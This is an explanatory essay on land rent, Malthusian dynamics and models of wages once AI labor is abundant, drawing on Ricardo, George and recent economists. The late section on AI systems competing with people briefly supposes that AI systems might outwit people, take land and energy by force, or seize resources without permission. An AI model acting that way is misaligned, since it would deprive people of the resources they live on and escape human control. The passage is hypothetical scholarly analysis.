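# Can human ownership of scarce land and energy protect human welfare once AI labor is abundant?

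## What rent is, and why cheap machine labor raises the question

Most people live mainly on what they earn by working. A smaller number live on income from property, such as farm rent or mining royalties, and economists call them rentiers. The difference would matter much more in an economy with abundant machine labor, meaning work that AI systems and robots do in place of people. An employer who can get a job done by machine will not pay a person much more than the machine costs, so cheap machines could push wages below what people need. Factories can build more machines but not more land, so perhaps people could live on income from owning land and whatever else stays scarce. That would work only if the income were large enough, ordinary people owned its source, and someone enforced their claim to it.

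The answer also depends on what protection means. At a minimum, ownership would have to give people more income than they need to survive. A more demanding standard is a constant share of a growing economy, so that owners keep pace with everyone else. People may also want control over their own future, including a say in what happens to their town and their government, which money does not automatically buy. Owners' income can rise even as their share of the economy and their influence fall. Suppose landowners receive 10 of the 100 units an economy produces. If output grows to 2,000 units and their share drops to 1 percent, their income doubles to 20 units, but everyone else has 1,980 units, up from 90, with which to outbid or outvote them.

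### Ricardo's theory of rent

The standard account of why landowners can charge for the use of land comes from the English economist David Ricardo's *On The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* (1817). Ricardo limited the word rent to what a tenant pays to use "the original and indestructible powers of the soil." A farm with barns, drains and hedges costs more to lease than a bare one, but the difference is a return on the money spent on those improvements. Modern economists use a broader term, economic rent, for any payment to the owner of an input beyond what it takes to keep that input in use. A worker who earned nothing would stay at home, and a machine that earned nothing would not be replaced when it wore out. A field would still be there even if it earned nothing, so nearly the whole payment for land is economic rent.

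Suppose three grades of land yield 100, 80 and 60 sacks of grain for the same work. (Ricardo's figures were 100, 90 and 80 quarters of corn.) In a newly settled country with plenty of the best land, nobody pays rent because a farmer can use another plot for free. As the population grows, the best land fills up and some farmers have to start on the second grade. A farmer would then pay up to 20 sacks for a place on the best land, and competition among farmers lets the owner collect all 20. When farmers start on the third grade, the same competition raises the rent of the best land to 40 sacks and that of the second grade to 20.

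| Land in use | Rent on 100-sack land | Rent on 80-sack land | Rent on 60-sack land | Each farmer keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best grade only | 0 | not in use | not in use | 100 |
| Best and second | 20 | 0 | not in use | 80 |
| All three | 40 | 20 | 0 | 60 |

With one plot of each grade in use, owners collect 60 of 240 sacks, a quarter of the harvest, without having done anything to earn it. John Stuart Mill observed in *On Rent* (1848) that landowners are the only large class who draw an income from "something which neither they nor any one else have produced."

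Rent can arise even when all land is equally fertile, because some plots are closer to a market or because a tenant farms the same field more intensively. In another of Ricardo's examples, a tenant spends £1,000 on a field and harvests 100 quarters, then spends a second £1,000 on it and gets only 85 more. If 85 quarters is an acceptable return on £1,000, the landlord can demand the extra 15 from the first £1,000 as rent.

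Ricardo makes two other points that matter to anyone who hopes to live off land. First, rent tends to rise along with food prices. As farmers turn to worse soil, grain takes more work to grow, so its price rises relative to hats, cloth and shoes. Higher rent can offset this for landowners but not for people without land. Second, rent can fall while a country grows richer. Ricardo supposed four successive outlays of capital yielding 100, 90, 80 and 70 quarters of grain, 340 in all, with a total rent of 60. A better manure then adds 25 quarters to each. If people want no more grain than before, farmers drop the last outlay and the other three yield 345 quarters. People eat as well as before, but rent halves to 30. It recovers only when the population has grown enough to need the extra grain.

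### Henry George and the effect of inventions

Sixty years later the American writer Henry George argued almost the opposite in *Progress and Poverty* (1879). He claimed that every gain in productive power raises rent instead of wages, because workers need land and must pay its owners to use it.

Ricardo and George disagreed about demand. In Ricardo's account, the landlord loses because people want a fixed amount of grain. George thought that human wants had no such limit, and that satisfying them always took more land in the end. In the chapter *The Effect of Improvements in the Arts Upon the Distribution of Wealth*, he compared a French peasant, whom a few rods of ground could feed, with a French king, whose household, horses and dogs took hundreds of thousands of acres. He argued that saving labor anywhere, in printing or sewing as much as in plowing, leaves people free to want more of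 everything else. In his example, the worst land in use yields 20 for a given amount of labor and capital, and inventions then cut the effort needed by a tenth. Land of grade 18 now gives the return that grade 20 used to give, so cultivation spreads to it, rent on all better land rises by 2, and wages stay where they were. But George allowed that if there is enough land of grade 19 to employ everyone the inventions displaced, cultivation stops there, and workers and investors keep part of the gain.

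George then imagined inventions so perfect that production needed no labor at all. Wages and interest would fall to zero, and landowners would receive the whole product as rent. Anyone without land would live "at the whim or by the mercy of the land owners." This is the oldest clear statement of the puzzle. Owning land would fully protect the owners but leave everyone else unprotected, even if the owners chose to feed them well. George also assumed that the law would keep recognizing the owners' title.

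In the third edition of the *Principles* (1821), Ricardo still held that landlords and capitalists gain from machinery, but he now thought that replacing labor with it was often very harmful to laborers. The Scottish economist J. R. McCulloch disagreed. Ishii (2018), in *J. R. McCulloch on the Effect of Machinery*, recounts his argument that if the price of cotton goods fell by nine-tenths, people would buy far more of them or spend the savings on something else, and either way the new demand would put the displaced workers back to work. The next two centuries fit McCulloch's view better than Ricardo's. But his argument holds only if making the additional goods takes human workers, and it may not if machines can do the work.

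### Marginal product, shares and substitution

These arguments rest on the idea that, in a competitive market, an input's earnings are set by its marginal product, the extra output from one more unit of it. *When Did Growth Begin?* (Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2021) gives the example of an ice cream maker with one machine and one worker. A second worker has to share the machine and so adds less ice cream than the first, and a third adds even less. No employer will pay any of them more than the last one adds. Similarly, what Ricardo's farmers can earn on the worst land in use sets what farmers keep everywhere.

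Whether an input earns rent therefore depends on whether people can make more of it. A fixed factor is an input whose quantity investment cannot increase, and land is the usual example. A reproducible factor is an input people can make more of, such as machines, chips or machine labor. Ricardo remarked that if each year's new machines were worse than the last year's, the owners of the older, better machines would collect rent on them as landlords do. Machine owners do not collect such rent because a rival can order a machine that is as good or better.

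A factor share is the part of total income that goes to the owners of one kind of input. Whether the owners of an input in fixed supply gain share as all other inputs multiply depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily producers can replace one input with another. It is the percentage change in the ratio of two inputs that producers use for each 1 percent change in the ratio of their prices.

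Suppose the number of machines grows by 10 percent and the amount of land stays the same. With an elasticity of 0.5, the rent of an acre has to rise by about 20 percent relative to the earnings of a machine before producers accept the new mix. Because there are also 10 percent more machines, total land income rises by only about 10 percent relative to total machine income, and land's share goes up. With an elasticity of 2, rent rises by only 5 percent relative to a machine's earnings, so land's share goes down. In general, for small changes, the ratio of land income to machine income grows by (1/σ − 1) times the growth in machines per acre, where σ is the elasticity. As machines per acre increase, land's share rises if σ is below one, falls if it is above one, and stays the same if it equals one. Landowners' income can still rise while their share falls if the whole economy grows fast enough.

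### Malthusian dynamics and the escape from them

For most of history, people were the reproducible factor. In *An Essay on the Principle of Population* (1798), the English clergyman Thomas Robert Malthus described a country that grows just enough food for seven million people. The population rises to seven and a half or eight million before the food supply increases, so each person eats less. Because there are more laborers than the work requires, wages fall, while food prices rise. Couples put off marriage, children become harder to raise, and the population stops growing. Meanwhile, cheap labor encourages farmers to plow new ground and manure the land they already farm. The food supply catches up, life becomes tolerable, people marry earlier, and the cycle begins again. Economists use the term "Malthusian dynamics" for population growth that continues until scarce resources push income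 down to subsistence.

Malthus thought population would always outgrow the food supply because population could double every 25 years, while food production could at best grow by the same fixed amount in that time. At those rates, seven million people would become 112 million in a century, with food for 35 million.

English history before 1600 fits Malthus's mechanism fairly well, although the pull toward subsistence was weak. Plagues halved the population between 1300 and 1450, and real wages rose steeply. The population then recovered, wages fell, and by 1630 both were almost exactly at their 1300 levels. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate from wages before and after the Black Death of 1348 that a population 1 percent smaller meant wages about 0.7 percent higher. They also find that doubling real income added only 3 to 6 percentage points per decade to population growth. The country therefore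 needed more than a century to recover half the population lost to a plague, and several generations could live well above subsistence in the meantime.

The escape began with technology. In the same estimates, productivity in England did not grow before 1600, grew by about 2 percent per decade until 1800, and grew by about 5 percent per decade from 1810 to 1860. Steam power mattered as much. England had drawn most of its energy from draft animals, human muscle and firewood, which all require a lot of land. Between 1700 and 1850, energy use in England and Wales rose more than tenfold, with nearly all of the increase coming from coal. Steinsson, in a short account of the study, attributes much of the rapid growth after 1760 to the fact that scarce land no longer limited production as tightly. The weight of land in production, meaning the percentage rise in output from 1 percent more land, fell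 from 0.54 before the Industrial Revolution to 0.29 in 1860, while the weight of labor rose from 0.23 to 0.36.

England's population grew from 6 million in 1740 to almost 20 million in 1860, and this held wages down for decades. Families became smaller only in the late nineteenth century, when the link between income and births reversed and richer parents began to have fewer children. Bouscasse and colleagues suggest that this happened because education had become more valuable, which made it worth spending more on each child, and because wives had gained bargaining power within marriage.

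The model that Bouscasse and colleagues use gives a rough estimate of how much each change mattered. In it, the logarithm of the long-run wage equals a constant plus μ/(αγ), where μ is productivity growth, α is the weight of land and γ is the response of population growth to income. With productivity growth of 6 percent per decade and land at its pre-industrial weight, wages would eventually settle at about 4 times the level of an economy without growth. With land at its 1860 weight, they would settle at about 19 times that level, even if parents had never chosen smaller families. The 19 is calculated, not observed, but it suggests that the falling importance of land could have raised wages a great deal without any change in births.

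*Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (Korinek, 2024) describes how labor replaced land as the scarce factor of production. In the Malthusian age, land was scarce and people were reproducible, so one more worker was economically dispensable. In the industrial age, machines became the reproducible factor and workers became scarce. Output in advanced countries rose about 20-fold, and wages rose too.

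This record counts heavily against George's prediction that progress would hold wages near a bare living. In a passage that the website Wealth and Want reprints, George made the milder claim that wages would fall as a proportion of the product, though the amount might stay the same or even increase. The English figures do not support that version either, at least up to 1860, because land was becoming less important in production and labor more important. George's argument required land to stay indispensable to whatever people wanted more of, and coal had already weakened that condition. Workers also escaped bare-living wages because their numbers grew more slowly than the machines and methods that needed them. Parents can choose to have fewer children, but that would not limit the supply of machine labor.

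### What counts as scarce

City sites come closest to Ricardo's ideal because nobody can make a second plot at the same crossroads, although builders can add floors. The area of farmland is nearly as fixed. People can add to it by draining swamps and clearing forests, but economists count that as investment. Better farming methods, however, can leave the worst fields idle and lower the rent on the rest.

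Ricardo did not count payments for minerals such as coal or stone as rent in the strict sense, because the buyer takes the mineral away. A mine owner is selling off a stock, and must save part of the proceeds to have any income after the ore runs out. That stock can still be worth a lot. George reported prices in the hundreds of millions of dollars for the mines of the Comstock lode, a silver deposit in Nevada. He contrasted them with the California gold diggings of 1849, where nobody owned the ground and anyone could dig. The gain there went into wages, so that cooks in San Francisco restaurants earned $500 a month.

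Ricardo argued that people do not pay for air and water because their supply is unlimited, and sunlight is free for the same reason. But collecting sunlight takes space, and sunny land near electricity users is limited. Any rent from sunlight will therefore go mostly to whoever owns the land or roof.

A grid connection, the right and the equipment to draw large amounts of power at a given place, is also scarce, but only temporarily, because more cables and transformers can be built. A site that already has a connection can command a high price while others wait years for theirs. Economists call this temporary income quasi-rent. It lasts until enough new connections are built, which may be long enough to make an owner rich but probably not to support the owner's grandchildren.

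## Models of wages and rents when machines can do the work

The simplest way to model machine labor is to count it as extra workers. Korinek and Stiglitz (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*, write an economy's output as

Y = F(K, H + M)

where H is human labor, M is machine labor, and K is the capital that both work with, such as buildings and equipment. Because the formula adds H and M together, an employer has no reason to prefer one to the other, and a person earns the same wage as a machine that does the same work. The two economists also assume that every input earns its marginal product and that doubling all inputs doubles output.

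### How machine labor moves income from workers to owners

One more unit of machine labor raises output by its marginal product, and its owner receives that full amount. The extra unit also makes labor less scarce relative to capital, so the wage falls and the return on capital rises. Korinek and Stiglitz prove that the total loss in wages equals the total gain to capital, so everyone other than the owner, taken together, neither gains nor loses.

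The proof starts from the fact that, when doubling all inputs doubles output, payments to labor and capital use up the whole output:

(H + M) × w + K × r = Y

Here w is the wage and r is the return on a unit of capital. When M rises by one small unit, the right side rises by w. The left side also rises by w, which is the new unit's own pay, plus the change in the wage for all existing labor and the change in the return on all existing capital. Those last two terms must therefore add up to zero:

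(H + M) × (change in w) + K × (change in r) = 0

Suppose 100 people work with 100 units of capital, and output is the square root of K times L, where K is capital and L is all labor, human and machine. Output is 100, and workers and capital owners get 50 each. If one machine worker is added, output rises to about 100.50. The machine's owner gets 0.50 of that, the 100 human workers get 49.75 and the capital owners get 50.25. The human workers lose a quarter of a unit, and the capital owners gain it without doing anything. The result holds for any input that labor needs, so the gain could go to landowners instead.

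### What happens when capital can grow too

That calculation holds capital fixed, but a higher return on capital encourages people to build more of it. If capital grows as fast as labor, the wage returns to its old level. Korinek and Stiglitz conclude that when every input other than human labor is reproducible, the economy can keep growing just by adding machines and equipment, while wages hold steady and the human share of income goes to zero. In the example above, if capital and total labor both grow 1,000-fold, the 100 people still earn a combined 50, while total income rises from 100 to 100,000.

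In this case, people without property would be no poorer than before, though far poorer than the owners of machines. The transition could still hurt them, because if machine labor arrives faster than the buildings and equipment it needs, wages drop until capital catches up. Korinek and Stiglitz cite research suggesting this may take decades.

Wages could rise. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) compares robots to immigrants. If immigrants have the same skills as the existing population, wages eventually return to where they were. If their skills differ, the existing workers gain as a group, because each side can concentrate on what it does relatively well. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) points out that the wage equals labor's share of output multiplied by output per worker. A falling labor share is therefore weak evidence that workers are getting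 poorer. If the share halves while output per worker triples, the wage goes up by half.

### What happens when land is fixed

All of this changes if production also needs something that nobody can make more of. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, explains why with a thought experiment. If we copied the whole Earth, with every worker, tool and field, the two Earths together would produce twice as much as one. But if we copied only the workers and tools, twice as many of them would have to share the same land, so output would less than double and output per worker would fall. Korinek and Stiglitz also conclude that the fixed factor eventually limits growth, real wages fall, and the factor's owners collect the rents.

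A worked example shows how large these effects can be. Suppose output depends on labor L, capital K and land T:

Y = A × L^0.6 × K^0.3 × T^0.1

A is the level of technology, and L is human and machine labor combined. In this Cobb-Douglas formula, the elasticity of substitution is one and each factor's share of output equals its exponent. Labor always receives 60 percent of output, capital 30 percent and land 10 percent.

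Suppose L and K each grow 1,000-fold, with all the new labor coming from machines, while land stays the same. Output grows by a factor of 1,000^0.9, or about 501. Land still gets a tenth of output, so rent also rises about 501-fold. Labor still gets six-tenths, but 1,000 times as many workers share it, so the wage falls by about half.

For example, a household that used to earn 60 from work and 10 from renting out a plot of land now earns 30 from work and about 5,010 from land. A landless household that used to earn 60 now earns 30. If it used to rent a tenth of a plot for 1, that land now costs 501, almost 17 times its wage.

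Better technology does not solve this. Doubling A restores the wage to 60 but raises the rent on that piece of ground to about 1,002, still almost 17 times the wage, because the ratio of rent to wages depends on the number of workers per plot, not on A. The landless household can again buy as much of everything else as it used to, but it still cannot afford the ground.

But a household would need to own very little land to make up for its lost wages. Land that used to earn 0.06 in rent, a thousandth of the original wage, now earns 30, enough to cover the wage cut. That would not cover the rent on a tenth of a plot, so a household that wanted to keep using that much land would have to own about that much.

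Korinek and Stiglitz note that land can make workers worse off even if factories hardly need it, because people also consume land directly as housing. If rich owners occupy the good locations near a city center, workers have to live farther out and spend more time traveling, even if their wages buy as many manufactured goods as before.

In the example, owners of machines and capital receive about 90 percent of output, far more than landowners do. But the machine owners had to give up consumption to build those machines, have to keep replacing them, and face competition from anyone who builds more.

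This competition also limits how much continuing progress raises wages. When technology improves, machines earn more, so investors build more of them until the return falls back to what savers require. Trammell and Korinek show that if machines are perfect substitutes for people and land's share of income is constant, wages eventually stop growing even though technology keeps improving. Output and rent grow at the rate of technological progress divided by land's share. With a land share of 10 percent, progress of 1 percent a year makes output and rent grow by 10 percent a year.

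### How much depends on substitutes for land

The Cobb-Douglas formula keeps land's share at 10 percent by assumption. A constant-elasticity formula lets the share move. If X stands for the combined input of labor and capital, it is

Y = [(1 − γ) × X^((σ−1)/σ) + γ × T^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

where σ is the elasticity of substitution between land and everything else, and γ is land's weight. The marginal product of land, and so the rent on a unit of it, is γ(Y/T)^(1/σ). Multiplying by the amount of land and dividing by output gives land's share of income, γ(Y/T)^((1−σ)/σ). As before, land's share rises with growth only if σ is below one.

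The table repeats the 1,000-fold example for three values of σ. In each case total output starts at 100, the wage at 60 and land income at 10.

| Elasticity σ | Growth in output | Land's share afterwards | Land income afterwards | Wage afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10-fold | 99% | 982 | 0.006 |
| 1 | 501-fold | 10% | 5,010 | 30 |
| 2 | 816-fold | 0.35% | 286 | 54 |

Landowners become much richer in all three cases, but their income rises most in the middle one. When σ is 0.5, they receive almost all income, but the shortage of land prevents output from ever exceeding 10 times its starting level, however many machines people build. When σ is 2, landowners' income rises almost 29-fold while the economy grows 816-fold, so their share of total income shrinks.

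Workers do best when land is easy to replace. Their wage nearly disappears at an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, but falls by only a tenth at 2. Even at 2, the cost to a landless household of a tenth of a plot rises from 1 to 29, more than half its wage.

Korinek and Stiglitz argue that if σ is below one, land's growing share of income makes it increasingly profitable to invent ways of getting more out of land, until all technological progress is of this kind and determines how fast the economy grows. Trammell and Korinek think a hard limit is unlikely to bind in the foreseeable future, partly because natural resources now take less than 5 percent of income. They therefore treat an elasticity of one as the more useful case.

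### If some work resists automation

The models so far assume that machines can do everything. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) model a more gradual change. They define AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as AI that can do every task people can do. They divide work into small tasks and rank them by how much computing power a machine needs to do them. Machines take over the tasks that need the least first, then move up the ranking.

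Because production needs all the tasks, automating some of them can make people more valuable in the rest. Wages then depend on whether capital accumulates fast enough to keep up with automation. If it does, there are plenty of machines for the automated tasks, and people remain scarce in the others. If it doesn't, there are too many people for the remaining tasks, so some have to compete with machines, and the wage drops to what it costs to rent a machine for the same work.

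In one simulation by Korinek and Suh, machines take over 1 percent of the remaining tasks every year but never reach the last one. Output grows by about 2 percent a year, and wages rise forever. When they add a fixed factor, such as minerals, with a 10 percent share, wages peak after about 10 years. After about 25 years labor is no longer scarce, although some tasks still require people. The fixed factor makes each additional machine less productive, so investors eventually stop adding to the stock of machines. Automation continues, so it always ends up outpacing the accumulation of machines.

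This simulation leaves out improvements in general productivity. In a separate version of the model, machines also do research, technology improves faster and faster, and wages rise without limit. Korinek and Suh consider both forces plausible but do not combine them in one model, so their work does not show which would be stronger.

Other models predict better outcomes for workers because they have no fixed factor. Bond and Kremens (2023), in *Income and inequality under asymptotically full automation*, find that labor can keep a stable share of income even if machines eventually take over every task, provided automation is slow relative to the growth of capital. The United States met this condition in their calibration. But the calibration relied on a 2024 estimate of how fast AI would automate work, and Korinek and Suh's result suggests that scarce land would make the condition harder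 to meet.

People could also be the fixed factor. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) models an economy that needs both mental and physical work. Machines can do all the mental work, but at least one essential physical task still requires a person. If the two kinds of work combine in a Cobb-Douglas formula, labor's share settles at the weight of physical work, however much computing power there is. Workers would then be in the same position as landowners in the earlier example, but unlike landowners, they would lose it as soon as a robot could do the task.

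### Whether people spend the savings on land

The models above treat output as a single good, but people choose between machine-made goods and things that stay scarce, such as a house in a good location. When machine-made goods become cheap, people might spend the savings on better locations, which would push up rents. Or they might buy far more machine-made goods.

*Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (Song, 2026) uses a model to separate these possibilities. People start with a total of M units of a basic resource, which they can consume or turn into an automated good. They also compete for a fixed supply of sites. Prices are in units of the basic resource. As technology improves, the price q of the automated good falls toward zero, but total spending on it, qX, may rise or fall depending on the quantity X that people buy.

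Song assumes that people always divide their remaining spending between sites and the basic resource in the ratio β to γ (here γ is a measure of taste, not land's weight in production). Whatever they do not turn into automated goods, M − qX, they consume directly. Total rent must therefore be

total rent = (β/γ) × (M − qX)

Cheaper automated goods raise rents only if people spend less on them in total. Suppose β equals γ, and people have 100 units of the resource and spend 40 on automated goods. They consume the other 60 directly, so rent is also 60. Total income is then 160, with 100 from the resource and 60 from rent, which equals total spending of 40 on automated goods, 60 on the resource consumed directly, and 60 on rent. If spending on automated goods falls to 10, rent rises to 90. If that spending instead rises to 70 because people buy much more, rent falls to 30.

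Whether spending on the automated good rises or falls as the good becomes more plentiful depends on how quickly people tire of having more of it. Song measures this by the curvature of the benefit people get from the good. At a curvature of one, doubling the quantity halves the value of an additional unit, so total spending stays the same. Spending falls if the curvature is above one, because the value then drops by more than half, and rises if it is below one.

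In Song's numerical test, each person has 10 units of the resource and one site, β equals γ, and technology improves 100,000-fold. Rent per site falls by 3.716 when curvature is 0.6, does not change when it is 1, and rises by 7.131 when it is 1.8. Solving the equations before and after the improvement gives the rent levels and how many automated goods the rent would buy.

| Curvature | Rent at start | Rent at end | Automated goods the rent buys at start | At end |
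|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 3.77 | 0.05 | 0.38 | about 500 |
| 1 | 3.33 | 3.33 | 0.33 | about 33,000 |
| 1.8 | 2.78 | 9.91 | 0.28 | about 99,000 |

In the worst case for landowners, rent falls by almost 99 percent but still buys over 1,300 times as many automated goods as before. Landowners could live very well on what machines make, but could buy much less of the basic resource. Rent cannot exceed 10 in any of the cases because Song's model holds the total amount of the basic resource constant. The 501-fold increase in the earlier example was possible because machines could produce everything except land.

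Whether chips could play the role of land depends on how they limit production. Song finds that if better technology lets people get more and more out of a fixed stock of chips, the rent on it falls from 64 to almost zero. If the stock instead puts a hard cap on the supply of automated goods, the rent rises from 446 to 607. An input in fixed supply can therefore earn its owner almost nothing if people no longer need more of it.

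### Goods that only a person can make

The same reasoning might protect workers. Robots can't supply a concert by human musicians, even if they can play just as well. In *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), an essay for the research organization Forethought, Philip Trammell shows that even a mild taste for goods that require human labor could push labor's share of income toward 100 percent.

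In his example, a person's well-being is 10(1 − e^−K) + (1 − e^−L), where K is the quantity of machine-made goods and L is the quantity of human-made goods. Machine-made goods can add at most 10 units of well-being, and human-made goods at most 1. But when people already have plenty of machine-made goods, one more is worth almost nothing to them. With L fixed at 1, the share of spending that goes to human-made goods rises from 9 percent when K is 1 to 52 percent when K is 5 and 99 percent when K is 10.

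Trammell nevertheless expects labor's share to fall toward zero. One reason is that natural resources and unspoiled beaches would be scarce, like human performances, so landowners might receive the income rather than workers. Another is that human-made goods take time to enjoy. Many people would not watch a mediocre film even if it were free, and if machines offer much better entertainment, a human concert may not be worth the evening.

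His third reason is that people keep inventing new things to want. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 might have predicted that people would eventually have enough horses, cheese and yurts, and would spend everything else on singers, but people invented cars and smartphones. Similarly, Coca-Cola's original drink fell from over half of US soda sales in 1940 to under a fifth today because other companies invented new drinks.

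This last argument also counts against landowners. Trammell lists land among the things people have found substitutes for, because they have developed ways of farming that need less of it. If AI systems are good at inventing substitutes, they might find them for good locations as well as for human singers. But his argument is about labor's share of income, and he thinks the level of wages could rise or fall.

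### Comparative advantage

Perhaps the best-known argument that people will keep well-paid jobs is comparative advantage, an idea from trade theory. Someone has a comparative advantage in a task if they give up less than others do by spending time on it. An investor who types fast still hires a slower typist, because the investor's time is worth more spent on deals. Everyone has a comparative advantage in something, even if they are worse than others at everything.

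The economics writer Noah Smith applies this to AI in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, a 2024 essay republished in 2026. In his example, a certain amount of computing power could produce $1,000 worth of medical care or $2,000 worth of electrical engineering in an hour, while a human doctor could produce $200 worth of care. Using the computing power for medicine would produce $1,000 less than using it for engineering, so the doctor keeps the job despite producing only a fifth as much care. Smith adds that a society made rich by AI would have more to spend on human services.

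The comparative advantage argument explains who does which job, but not what the job pays. Suppose computing power becomes so plentiful that its best use earns only $100 instead of $2,000. A doctor who does a fifth as much as the AI can then charge no more than $20. The doctor still has a comparative advantage in something, but may not earn enough to live on. Barnett makes the general point that comparative advantage is compatible with any wage, however low. He puts the chance that wages fall below subsistence within 20 years at about one in three.

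Smith replies that computing power will not become cheap in this sense, because a richer society will always find valuable new uses for it. That may be true as long as something limits the supply of AI without limiting people, such as the difficulty of making chips. But he accepts that the argument can fail if the limit is energy or land, which people also need. Owners of AI could then bid up the price of energy until others could not afford food. He therefore favors legal limits on how much land and energy data centers may use.

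### Work that growth does not depend on

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025), a chapter for a National Bureau of Economic Research volume, gives a more detailed account of what people might still do. It defines bottleneck work as work that must expand for the economy to keep growing, perhaps including energy production, logistics and science. Supplementary work, perhaps including hospitality, crafts and live performance, can stay at its present level without limiting growth.

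In his model, machines eventually do all the bottleneck work, although people may do some of it alongside them. Some supplementary work may stay entirely human because replacing the people who do it would take too much computing power. But the computing power needed to replace them also caps their pay. If replacing a worker takes 10 units of computing power, and each unit could produce 5 units of output elsewhere, nobody will pay that worker more than 50 units of output. The cap stays the same however large the economy becomes, so labor's share of income goes to zero.

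Even so, Restrepo argues that total wages would be at least as high as before AI. He considers a small, representative group of workers who move to a zone without AI and produce what they did before. If their wages outside the zone were lower than the value of that output, the move would raise total output. But a competitive economy already arranges production so that no move can raise output, so their wages outside the zone must be at least that high.

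The argument fails if land is scarce, because the zone would need land too and would have to pay what the AI economy is willing to pay for it. Restrepo accepts this but expects AI to increase the supply of usable land and energy. He adds that even if it did not, the sum of wages and land rents would still rise, and "we own these other factors just as we own labor."

In the 1,000-fold example, wages and rent on the original plot together rise from 70 to about 5,040, which is consistent with his claim about the sum. But the landless household's income still falls from 60 to 30. A few people can own all the land, whereas every worker has their own labor to sell.

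## Models in which AI systems compete with people for land and energy

In the models discussed so far, machines are property and their earnings go to people. Korinek (2018), in *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus*, drops that assumption and treats people and AI systems as two populations that live off the same fixed stock of land or energy.

### Two populations and one stock of land

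Economists normally count a loaf of bread as consumption and a new computer as investment. Korinek counts both as resources that someone or something absorbs in order to maintain itself, improve or multiply. "Humans consume food and machines absorb electricity," he told the Darden School of Business, but the economic function is the same. Each population also supplies labor, and each grows according to what its members absorb:

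next period's population = G(x) × this period's population

Here x is the amount of resources per member of the population, and G is a growth function that differs between people and machines. Subsistence is the level of x at which G equals one, so that the population neither grows nor shrinks. All of this applies even if an AI system is not conscious. *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy* (Korinek, 2018) gives a computer virus as one example of something that takes resources without permission.

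In the simplest version of the model, output is

Y = T^α × (A_h × L_h + A_m × L_m)^(1−α)

where T is land, α is its weight in production, L_h and L_m are the numbers of people and machines, and A_h and A_m are their productivities. Suppose T is 1, α is one half, and both productivities are 75. Each person needs 1 unit of output to subsist, and each machine needs a quarter of a unit. Solving the model shows where the two populations settle, depending on who owns the land.

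| Who owns the land | People | Machines | Output | Wage | Rent per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, before machines exist | 75 | 0 | 75 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| People | 100 | 200 | 150 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| People and machines, half each | 69 | 654 | 233 | 0.16 | 0.84 |
| Machines | 0 | 1,200 | 300 | 0.125 | none |

If people own all the land, machines allow it to support 100 people instead of 75. The wage falls by half, to the upkeep of a machine, because the number of machines grows until the last one produces just enough to cover its upkeep. Higher rent makes up for the lower wage. Korinek points out that the machines could be human property or legally free but penniless. The numbers are the same either way, so in this model the legal status of machines matters less than who owns the land.

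If machines own the land, output is twice as high, but the wage of 0.125 is too low for people to live on. Korinek uses this case to reject the common idea that an economy needs human customers, since the machines buy everything it produces.

When people own everything, running machines helps them only if (1 − α) × A_m/s_m is greater than A_h/s_h, where α is land's weight, A_m and A_h are the work done by a machine and a person, and s_m and s_h are their upkeep. If α is one half, a machine has to do more than twice as much work per unit of upkeep as a person. The threshold is this high because people live partly on rent, while a machine's work alone has to cover its upkeep. Below the threshold, every machine takes resources that would have supported more people.

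Wherever people survive in the table, each ends up with exactly 1 unit, because in the model the population grows until income falls to subsistence. Landowners who had fewer children would do better. If they owned all the land and their number stayed at 75, each would receive 1.25 units. If the upkeep of a machine then fell by 90%, each would receive about 10 units, nearly all of it rent.

Korinek's main result is that if machines keep becoming more productive, wages and the number of people both fall toward zero, with three exceptions. People survive if AI systems never acquire property of their own, if they have no use for the land and other fixed factors that human goods require, or if they need something that only human labor can make.

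The exception about property is stricter than the example requires. If people kept half the land permanently and the upkeep of machines fell to a tenth, the number of people would rise from 69 to about 574, because half of the much larger rent would support more people. People die out in the example only if their share of the land keeps shrinking.

Korinek lists several ways that could happen. AI systems could accumulate property legally because they produce more than people do or are more willing to save. They could also outwit people or take what they want by force.

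### How the competition might unfold

Korinek and Stiglitz describe the likely stages. At first there are few AI systems, and much of what they need, such as silicon, is of little interest to people. People as a group gain from higher productivity and from trade. The people who gain most own something AI systems need, such as patents or programming skills, but incomes already fall for people whose skills have lost their value.

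AI systems then multiply, because making more of them keeps getting cheaper. The computing power that a dollar buys has doubled about every two years, a roughly 1,000-fold increase over 20 years. Technology has hardly reduced the food and housing needed to raise a person. As the AI population grows, it bids up the price of land and energy until people with ordinary incomes can no longer afford them.

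In the last stage, the population falls. Korinek and Stiglitz do not think this requires famine, because people now choose how many children to have. The population would fall if more and more couples decided they could not afford the space, education and prospects they want for their children. It would be hard to tell that hardship was causing the decline, because families also shrank in late nineteenth-century England while incomes were rising.

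New supplies of energy could delay these outcomes. Korinek and Stiglitz estimate that people use only about 0.1 percent of the energy that the Earth receives from the Sun, and far more is available beyond the Earth. But after about ten doublings, people would be using all the solar energy that reaches the Earth. That would take 20 years if energy use doubled as often as computing power per dollar has.

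Korinek suggested in 2018 that the competition might already have begun, with technology companies in the role of the AI systems, because they absorb a lot of resources, grow richer and give their shareholders little control. He also pointed to high land prices in Silicon Valley, programmers' high pay and labor's falling share of income. This is weak evidence, because all of it is also consistent with an ordinary boom in an industry that people own.

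### How low wages could fall

In Korinek's model, people lose out because machines keep improving. Barnett reaches a similar conclusion by assuming that improvement eventually stops. He accepts that AI could raise wages for many years, since more AI researchers would mean more inventions. But if productivity grew by just 1 percent a year for 30,000 years, it would increase by a factor of about 10^129, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. He therefore assumes that at some point there will be little left to invent. From then on, each additional AI worker would leave less land and energy for all the others, and no new technology would make up for it.

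As long as all workers are human, Malthusian dynamics keep wages from staying below subsistence. AI workers remove this limit, because wages can fall until they only just cover the cost of running one more AI system.

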